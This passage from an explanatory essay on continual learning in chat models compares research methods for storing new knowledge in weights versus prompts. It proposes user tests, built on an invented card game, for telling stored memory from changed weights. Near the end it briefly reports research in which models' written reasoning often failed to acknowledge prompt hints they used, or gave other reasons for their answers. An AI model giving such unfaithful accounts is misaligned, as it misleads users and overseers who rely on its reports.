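| Chosen layers, with the penalty | 35.4% | 20.5% |
| Always the last ten layers | 28.8% | 20.1% |

The new method forgot far less than SEAL. But after 100 passages, the model trained with it answered fewer questions correctly than the same model without that training. Always updating the last ten layers preserved old answers almost as well, so the model's choice of layers mainly helped it learn each new passage.

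In a second experiment, the model read long documents in pieces and then answered a question about each document. On 40 shorter documents, it got 42.3% correct when the pieces were written into its weights and 39.3% when it had a summary in its prompt. On 20 longer ones, it got 37.0% and 36.0%. Wang and colleagues conclude that updating weights has an advantage over relying on context. But three percentage points on 40 documents is about one question, so the safer conclusion from this comparison is that the two methods did about equally well.

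### Sleep and dreaming

Another way to protect old knowledge is to store new knowledge in weights that weren't in use before. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) builds on the idea from *Nested Learning* that some parts of a model should change quickly and others slowly. While the model is "awake", it takes in text and its fast parts adapt. From time to time it "sleeps", taking in nothing new, and moves what the fast parts hold into slower ones.

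Before updating its fast parts, the system adds a small group of new weights to a slower part. After the update, it trains the enlarged model to reproduce the outputs of its earlier version. This is distillation again, with the earlier version as the teacher. This step changes only the new weights, so it can't overwrite the old ones.

In the next stage, called "dreaming", the model writes practice texts about the new material, and the system fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each promising text. If a copy then does better on a test, the system rewards the model for writing that text. Over time, the model should get better at writing texts worth training on.

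On SQuAD questions without the passages, the base model scored 31.9%. Training it directly on a passage raised this to only 33.4%, while the full method reached 48.9%. Without dreaming, the score was 35.7%, so dreaming accounts for most of the gain. SEAL, an earlier method that also trains on texts the model writes, reached 46.7%. With 200 passages, the full method still scored 46.2%, but it trained on them all in a single run. A user's chats arrive one after another, and SEAL almost completely failed when Wang and colleagues gave it passages that way.

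In a test closer to that situation, the models learned to translate from Manchu and then from Kalamang, neither of which was in their training data. A model that relied only on its context lost most of its ability when it had to handle both in sequence. A model with three stages of consolidation did nearly as well as when it learned each language separately. This is good evidence that the method reduces forgetting, though two languages are a short sequence compared with years of chats. The system also has a limited supply of new weights, because in practice engineers build them in from the start and switch them on later.

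Terms in this field can be misleading. *Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (Lee, McLeish and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that turns its context into "fast weights" before clearing its KV cache. Those weights start from zero for every new sequence, so they wouldn't carry anything from the boiler chat to the bicycle chat. "Dreaming" also has several meanings. Behrouz and colleagues use it for a process that produces training data, while OpenAI uses it for one that writes and revises text about the user. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) uses it for organising Claude's memory and correcting mistakes.

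### Different changes suit different methods

Most of these papers test a new method against a few others on tasks that suit it. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026) instead tests eight existing methods on the same sequences of tasks, nearly always with the same model, Qwen3-8B.

Two of the methods only edit the prompt. One is the list of separate lessons that Zhang, Hu and colleagues proposed as a remedy for collapsing summaries. Another two fine-tune the weights on correct answers, and one of them, self-distillation, also pulls the model towards its own earlier behaviour. Two use online reinforcement learning. The last two compress material, for example into a specially trained KV cache.

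| What changed | What worked | What didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Three unrelated tasks in turn | Self-distillation | Prompt editing, compression |
| Facts in Wikipedia, month by month | Online reinforcement learning, modestly | Plain fine-tuning, self-distillation |
| The link between company reports and share prices, 2015 to 2020 | Self-distillation, a trained KV cache | Prompt editing, one form of reinforcement learning |
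| A web application, through the agent's own actions | A list of lessons, and fine-tuning | Every method on long chains |

The three unrelated tasks were using software tools, answering financial questions and answering biology questions, with 500 training examples each. One prompt-editing method improved by almost 40% on the financial questions, then lost nearly all of that gain while it adapted to biology. Self-distillation was the only method that finished at or above its starting level on all three. So software that keeps rewriting a prompt can also erase earlier gains. But this loss is easy to prevent, because a product can save the finance prompt and load it again for financial questions.

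Many of the supposed changes in the Wikipedia test were only edits to formatting. Before the researchers removed these and gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, self-distillation's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15, where 1 is perfect. After these corrections, the damage largely disappeared, and plain fine-tuning and self-distillation neither learned the new facts nor harmed the old ones. The two reinforcement-learning methods raised the score on the last month's facts from 0.17 to about 0.22, which is still poor. If the date of a boiler repair changes, correcting one line in a summary is clearly better than using any of these methods.

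In the share-price test, a model predicted whether a share would rise or fall in the 30 days after a company's annual report. Any single report is weak evidence, so a model can improve only by accumulating evidence over many of them. Self-distillation raised accuracy on later years from near 50% to about 62%, but this figure is uncertain because each year had only 50 test reports. In the web application, a list of lessons raised a 32-billion-parameter model from 32.4% to 46.5% on chains of three actions. Fine-tuning on a larger model's successful runs raised the 8-billion-parameter model from zero to 40.0%.

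The paper concludes that no method suits every kind of change, and that editing the prompt isn't enough in most of the settings. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second depends more on the details. The main tests used one fairly small model that couldn't write out its reasoning, and a larger model might make much better use of a prompt. The ranking of the methods that change the model's weights may not last either. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) challenges the belief that reinforcement learning protects against forgetting, because standard versions still forgot earlier tasks when models were trained on a varied series of problems with images. The alternative it proposes reduced forgetting by 13.7% on one 8-billion-parameter model.

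### Whether the weights are the better place

Even if training could reliably store a conversation without damaging anything else, the model would in some ways use the information worse than it does from a prompt. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same made-up information in its prompt or through fine-tuning, then asked questions that required a small inference from it.

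The clearest test used descriptions of fictional celebrities. For the celebrities being tested, the training examples gave the name before the description, for instance that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". The model then had to name the celebrity from the description. It was almost always right with all the examples in its prompt, but after fine-tuning on them it was almost always wrong, and chose other celebrities whose names had come at the end of training examples.

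The way models train helps explain this. If the secretary's file contains the sentence "The Hallbergs live in flat 12", training on it raises the probability of "flat 12" after "The Hallbergs live in". It doesn't directly raise the probability of "the Hallbergs" after "Flat 12 is home to". A person who had read the sentence could complete both phrases, and so could a model with the sentence in its prompt, but the fine-tuned model may be able to complete only the first.

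The gap was smaller in other tests. Lampinen and colleagues built a network of facts about 110 categories of animals and objects, replacing the real words with invented ones so that the model couldn't rely on its earlier training. Putting the material in the prompt still worked better, but fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals, perhaps because the model could also infer the answer from related facts. When the model had only one fact about a category, which larger category it belonged to, having the material in the prompt helped very little.

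The researchers also made fine-tuning work much better. They put the material in a model's prompt, asked the model to restate the facts, reverse them and draw conclusions, and added its answers to the training data. For the celebrities, fine-tuning on this larger set worked about as well as putting the material in the prompt, and for the network of facts it often worked better. Fine-tuning could store the conclusions in the weights, but the model had first drawn them with the facts in its context.

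This fits the results on sleep, where training on a passage achieved little until the model also wrote practice texts about it. Context distillation has the same advantage because it trains the student on replies in which the teacher has already applied the text to a request. If one of the requests asks who lives in flat 12, the student can learn the fact in that direction too. So the best methods for changing the weights rely on the model's ability to work from its prompt, and the two ways of adapting are less opposed than the dispute suggests.

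In *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, Lampinen argues that researchers have worried too much about catastrophic forgetting. Companies train large models in several very different stages, which wouldn't work if each stage wiped out what the model had learned in the one before. Larger networks forget less, partly because different tasks tend to change different weights, as in the example with the input $(0, 1)$. Some of what a network appears to have forgotten is still there, and retraining its last layers can recover it. The near-total loss that Wang and colleagues measured with SEAL may therefore be a poor guide to much larger models.

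Lampinen considers cumulative learning the harder problem. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, but language models don't do this as reliably as one might hope, given how much they have already learned. This is close to Byrnes's complaint. Context distillation alone wouldn't solve the problem, because if the teacher model doesn't understand a linear algebra textbook in its prompt, the student won't either. But a developer could distil the book one chapter at a time. Once the first chapter's concepts were in the weights, the model might understand the second chapter well enough to teach the next copy. Byrnes's argument allows for this, since it applies only while the weights stay fixed. None of the experiments here taught a subject this way.

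### What chat products do now

As of late 2026, no major consumer chat product is known to update its weights for each user. The memory features of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini store and search text instead. A smaller product might update weights, or a company might be testing this privately. But two of the researchers behind the sleep method wrote in Google Research's *The sleep framework*, published on 27 October 2026, that deployed models "remain largely static".

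Lampinen thinks the main obstacles are practical. Updating weights often, or differently for different users, is expensive and technically difficult, though it should get easier as smaller models become more capable. A company that gave every user an adapter would have to store millions of them and load the right one for each request. It would also have to check that no adapter made the model less safe, whereas now it has only one set of weights to check because all users share it.

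Users couldn't read or correct an adapter as they can a summary. An adapter would also work with only one model, so the company would have to make a new adapter from the old chats or the summary when it released its next model. It would therefore need to keep the text anyway.

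## Tests that tell stored text from changed weights

Users can't inspect a chatbot's weights, but they can test whether a lesson is stored in text or in the weights. They can teach the assistant something arbitrary, change or remove the stored text, and see whether its answers change too. The five tests described here need only a chat product's ordinary controls.

The lesson should be something the model couldn't already know. Suppose a tester invents a card game called Lantern, in which an even card can take only a higher card and an odd card only a lower one. The tester plays some rounds with the assistant and corrects its mistakes until the product has stored the rule. The tester then writes 40 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a four can take a nine (yes) or a five can take a nine (no), and asks each in a new chat so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. The tester also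 asks the same questions from an account that was never taught Lantern, to measure how well the model does without the lesson.

A model that doesn't know Lantern will probably guess that higher cards beat lower ones, as in most games. That guess is always right for odd cards and always wrong for even ones, so if 20 of the 40 questions are about each kind, the model scores exactly 20. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, dealt with lucky guesses by questioning a model about invented facts before teaching it any, then discarding the 12.6% for which it already ranked the intended answer first.

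### Removal: turning memory off

The tester asks the questions with memory on and again with it off. If the lesson is only in the stored text, the score with memory off should fall to that of an account that was never taught the lesson. If the lesson is in the weights, the score should stay high.

ChatGPT's temporary chats suit this test. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, users choose between "Personalized" and "Unpersonalized" before the first message, and neither kind of chat creates or updates memories. The test questions therefore can't add to what the product has stored. Unpersonalized chats also ignore custom instructions and plugins, so the tester should clear or disable those first to keep them from differing between the two conditions.

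Following older advice about temporary chats can invalidate the test. Zahn (2026), in *ChatGPT*, reported in late August that these chats could now use saved memories, but OpenAI's help page for the Mac app describes a temporary chat as a blank slate.

In Claude, the tester can turn memory off for one chat in the "+" menu before sending the first message. Claude then neither uses memory nor searches past chats. But the chat stays in the history, and Anthropic warns that Claude can find it from other chats, so Claude could find the test questions from one condition while being tested in the other. Turning off "Search and reference chats" for the whole test prevents this. An incognito chat leaves nothing in the history, but Claude can still read the user's custom styles and personal preferences during the chat, according to Anthropic's *Use incognito chats*.

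### Transplant: moving the text

Next, the tester copies the summary into a new account that runs the same model. The new account should do about as well as the old one if the lesson is in the text, and no better than the untaught one if the lesson is only in weights trained for the old account. The tester can also try a different model. Success would be strong evidence that the lesson is in the text, but failure might only mean that the second model is worse at card games.

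It's safer to paste the summary at the top of each new chat than to use an import feature. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* says that Claude extracts key information from the pasted text and may not keep personal details unrelated to work, so it could easily leave out a card game. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* describes importing whole chats, which would give the new account more than the summary. Even with pasting, a model may treat text from the user a little differently from text in its memory, and the summary a product displays may be incomplete, so a somewhat lower score in the new account wouldn't prove that the weights had changed.

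In *Externalise the Memory*, Tu (2026) ran strict versions of both tests on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a cube. A language model that could also read images controlled the arm, using a store of written lessons and pictures from earlier attempts. Tu kept the store unchanged during the test. One fine-tuned version of the model succeeded 34 percentage points more often with the store than without it, over 100 attempts each. The same store raised the success rates of three other fine-tuned versions from 19–26% to 53–55%, so the benefit transferred with the store. On a harder task, the gain was 6 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

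### False edit: changing a stored fact

The tester now swaps "even" and "odd" in the stored rule, which reverses the answer it gives to every question, and asks the 40 questions again. An assistant that scored 34 and follows the new text equally well should now score about 6 by the real rules. A model with no information about Lantern would score about 20, so a score of 6 can't come from guessing or from losing the lesson.

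The old chats could hide the effect of editing the summary, because they still contain the real rule. The assistant might look it up there, or the product might rebuild the summary from them and undo the edit. The tester should delete those chats or turn off access to them, and check the stored text again after the last question.

An assistant that follows the edit may still have information about Lantern in its weights, since text in the prompt can override that information. It would be more informative if the assistant kept giving the real answers after the tester had removed every other copy of the rule, because changed weights would then be a serious possibility.

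### Transfer: asking about new cases

Suppose the lessons used only cards from two to seven, and the tester now asks about eights, nines and tens, which the rule also covers. An assistant whose notes only list the results of earlier rounds may fail this test.

Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, put a limit on what such a list can achieve. If the notes record $n$ of $N$ possible cases, and the model answers unrecorded cases correctly with probability at most $a$, then

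$$\text{accuracy} \le \frac{n}{N} + \Big(1 - \frac{n}{N}\Big)a .$$

With cards from two to ten, Lantern has 72 pairings of different ranks. If the notes record 18 of them and the model guesses the rest, its accuracy averages at most $0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.5$, or 62.5%. But if the notes include the rule, or the model works it out from the 18 results, $a$ can approach 1 and the limit no longer applies. Good transfer with memory on therefore doesn't show that the weights have changed.

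Xu and colleagues propose testing transfer without the stored text as well. Answers about new cards should fall to the level of a model that was never taught the rule if the rule is only in the text, and stay above that level if training has put it into the weights. A poor result is harder to interpret, because a fine-tuned model may answer correctly on the cases it trained on and still fail on new ones, like the model that couldn't name the fictional celebrities from their descriptions. The test should therefore also include some of the training cases.

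### Savings: teaching the same thing twice

People often relearn something faster than they first learned it, even if they seem to have forgotten it. Ebbinghaus, in *Memory* (1885), used this to measure what people retain. If learning a list takes time $L$ and relearning it later takes $L_t$, the savings are

$$Q = \frac{L - L_t}{L}.$$

*Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure* (Murre and Chessa, 2022) gives Ebbinghaus's savings after 24 hours as 33.7%. At that rate, nonsense syllables that took 1,270 seconds to learn would take about 840 seconds to relearn the next day. *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve* (Murre and Dros, 2015) reports similar results from one person who spent 70 hours learning lists and relearning them up to 31 days later.

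To try this on an assistant, the tester deletes all the stored text about Lantern, then teaches the game to both the old account and the untaught one. Both should need about the same number of corrections if the lesson was stored only in the text, but the old account should need fewer if the weights retained some of it.

Murre and Chessa note that learners get better at the procedure itself, and that results are unreliable when the learner has to get everything right once. Both problems apply here. A tester will get better at explaining Lantern, so both accounts should receive the same scripted rounds on the same day. Eight right answers out of ten is a better target than a perfect score.

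Savings, meaning faster learning of something learned before and forgotten, can reveal changes in weights that ordinary questions miss. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, trained speech-recognition models on one language and then switched them to another, as happens to some children adopted abroad. In one case, accuracy on the first language fell to 25.9%, about the same as when the model was given shuffled sound. Yet models with this kind of history relearned their first language 14% faster than models that had never trained on it learned it.

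Zhou found savings for single facts in a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, which relearned a fact in about 18% fewer updates than it needed to learn one it had never seen. One version of the model learned the correct answer to a question, another saw the same names and answers without the link between them, and a third learned a wrong answer. All three then trained on about 3,000 other facts. Afterward, the first version relearned the correct answer faster than the second. The third had no such advantage, so practice with the question alone didn't explain the result. The first version had only partly forgotten its answers, though, so the result is weaker evidence about lessons that seem completely forgotten.

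Finding no savings proves less. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) studied networks that had learned the rules of an artificial grammar and were then trained on something else. At first they relearned most of the lost rules faster than a new network could learn them, but this advantage disappeared after longer training. Zhou and Plantinga and colleagues also measured relearning through further training, which chat users can't do. A faint trace in the weights might not speed up learning from corrections in a chat. Even if it did, an 18% saving on a dozen corrections would be about two corrections, so the tester would have to repeat the experiment many times to detect it.

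### The predictions

| Test | If stored text carries the lesson | If weights changed for this account carry it |
|---|---|---|
| Removal: turn memory off | Score falls to the untaught level | Score stays high |
| Transplant: paste the summary into a new account | New account does about as well as the old one | New account stays at the untaught level |
| False edit: reverse the stored rule | Answers reverse | Answers may keep to the real rule |
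| Transfer: ask about new cards with memory off | Score is at the untaught level | Score is above the untaught level if the model learned the rule |
| Savings: delete the text and teach again | Both accounts need about as many corrections | The old account needs fewer |

The lesson could also be in both the stored text and the weights. The score with memory off would then fall only part of the way, and the old account would still show some savings. If the company had trained the shared model on the Lantern chats, even the untaught account might improve after the next release. Before teaching the game, the tester should turn off the setting that allows training on chats to rule that out.

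### An invented result

In an invented example, a chatbot answers 34 of 40 questions correctly with memory on, 21 with memory off, and 33 in a new account with the summary pasted in.

The first two scores are 85% and 52.5%, a gap of 32.5 percentage points. The standard error estimates how much a gap like this would vary by chance if the tester repeated the experiment:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{40} + \frac{0.525 \times 0.475}{40}} \approx 0.097 .$$

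The gap is $0.325 / 0.097 \approx 3.35$ standard errors. If memory made no difference, a gap that large in either direction would occur in roughly one in a thousand experiments. A paired test would suit the design better, because the tester asked the same 40 questions both times. That test uses only the questions whose answers changed between right and wrong, and would give between 2.6 and 3.6 standard errors, depending on how many changed in each direction.

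The new account did almost as well as the old one, and about 3 standard errors better than the old account with memory off. The summary can therefore produce most or all of the improvement without any weights trained on the Lantern chats. The old account scored 21 with memory off, close to the 20 expected from guessing, so the experiment gives no sign that the weights hold the lesson.

It doesn't rule out a small change in the weights. With 21 right out of 40, the assistant's true accuracy with memory off could plausibly be from 37% to 68%. Narrowing that range to plus or minus five points would take nearly 400 questions. Tu had a similar problem when testing whether training could move the benefit of the stored lessons into the weights. The gain was one percentage point, but the test was too small to reliably detect the smallest effect Tu had set out to find. Tu withdrew the claim but did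 not call it refuted.

The calculation also treats the answers as independent. If the assistant gets the rule for even cards backwards, it may miss all 20 questions about them, so 40 questions about one rule provide less evidence than the formula assumes. Testing several invented games, each with its own summary, would be better than asking more questions about Lantern.

All three camps in this dispute could predict the scores of 34, 21 and 33, because none of them expects the weights to have changed. Xu and colleagues recommend asking which changed, the stored text or the weights. The tests can help answer that question, but not whether a change in the text should be called "learning".

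### Other explanations for a high score

If the assistant had still answered 33 questions correctly with memory off, the tester should have suspected a leftover copy of the rule before changed weights. OpenAI lists files in the user's Library and connected apps such as Gmail among the sources ChatGPT's memory can draw on. A tester who had emailed the rules of Lantern to a friend might have given ChatGPT another way to find them.

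Deletion is also easy to get wrong. In ChatGPT, "Don't mention this again" makes the assistant refer to something less often but doesn't delete the source. If the user turns off "Reference chat history", OpenAI schedules what ChatGPT remembered from past chats for deletion within 30 days, but the chats themselves stay, and turning memory on again may create new memories from them. For the savings test, the tester should delete the Lantern chats, the summary and any saved memories, then wait at least a month. Willison found in 2025 that archiving a chat kept it from influencing later ones, but OpenAI now includes archived chats among the places to clear.

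In Claude, pausing memory keeps the stored entries, while resetting it permanently deletes all of them, including those from projects. Past chats remain searchable unless the tester deletes them or turns search off. The rules also change. In August 2026, Anthropic said that turning memory off for an organisation would delete all its memory entries. By November, turning it off kept the entries, and Claude could use them again if the organisation's owner turned memory back on.

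The model may also change between sessions. Anthropic's *Conversation management* lists help articles on why Claude switched models during a conversation and on the removal of Claude Haiku 4.5 from the menu. If the tester asked every question with memory on one week and with memory off the next, a model update could create or hide a difference between the two sets of answers. The tester can make this much less likely by alternating between memory on and memory off within the same hour and recording which model answered.

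Researchers should also check that their tests can detect changed weights. They could fine-tune an open model on the Lantern chats and ask it the same questions without the text. If the score didn't rise above the untaught level, either the training had failed or the questions were poor. *Route to Remember* (2026) shows what success might look like. After training on its sessions, a model answered 59.9% of questions correctly, against 51.9% for the original model with extracted notes in its prompt. The trained model's score fell to 32.4% on material 80 sessions old.

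That model also tended to invent details the sessions had not recorded, including exact salaries and body weights. A tester could add questions about parts of Lantern that the lessons never covered, such as how many cards each player starts with. A confident invented answer would be only weak evidence of changed model weights, because models that rely on notes also make things up.

### Asking the assistant whether it has learned

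Asking the assistant whether it has learned from its user would be quicker, but its answer is weak evidence. A direct check for changed weights would require comparing them with the old ones, which the model doesn't have. If it replies that it has learned to play Lantern, that reply could come from the summary, the company's instructions about memory, or text about chatbots in its training data.

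*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can describe itself correctly without introspection. For example, it may call itself a transformer because its developers trained it to. To test for introspection, the researchers inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a running network and asked the model about its own state. The models could report that state accurately only some of the time.

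In an October 2026 review, van Duijn and colleagues call the evidence for such self-knowledge mixed, and any such ability narrow and unreliable. In one line of research, experimenters put hints about the right answer in the prompt. Models used the hints, but their written reasoning acknowledged them in only a minority of cases. An assistant could likewise use a line from its summary without mentioning it, or give a different reason for its answer.

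Some evidence, however, suggests that a change in a model's weights can affect what it reports about itself. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites models that could sometimes describe a rule they had picked up in training, even though nobody had stated it. But it also cites work in which a model's apparent advantage at describing itself came largely from similarities between models and did not require private access.

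*Don't Ask* (2026) found that when models rated one of their internal states, the rating often tracked a different state more closely than the one being rated. It concludes that researchers shouldn't use a self-report as a measure unless they have shown that it tracks the state the model was in before it was asked. To test claims about learning, researchers could fine-tune some copies of a model on Lantern, leave others unchanged, and ask each copy whether it had learned the game. The answers would be useful evidence only if they reliably distinguished the fine-tuned copies from the unchanged ones.

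An ordinary user can do a simpler check by adding a false line to the stored text about a second game, which the user and the assistant have never played. The user then asks the assistant whether it learned that game from their earlier chats. If it says yes, it is probably repeating what it has just read.
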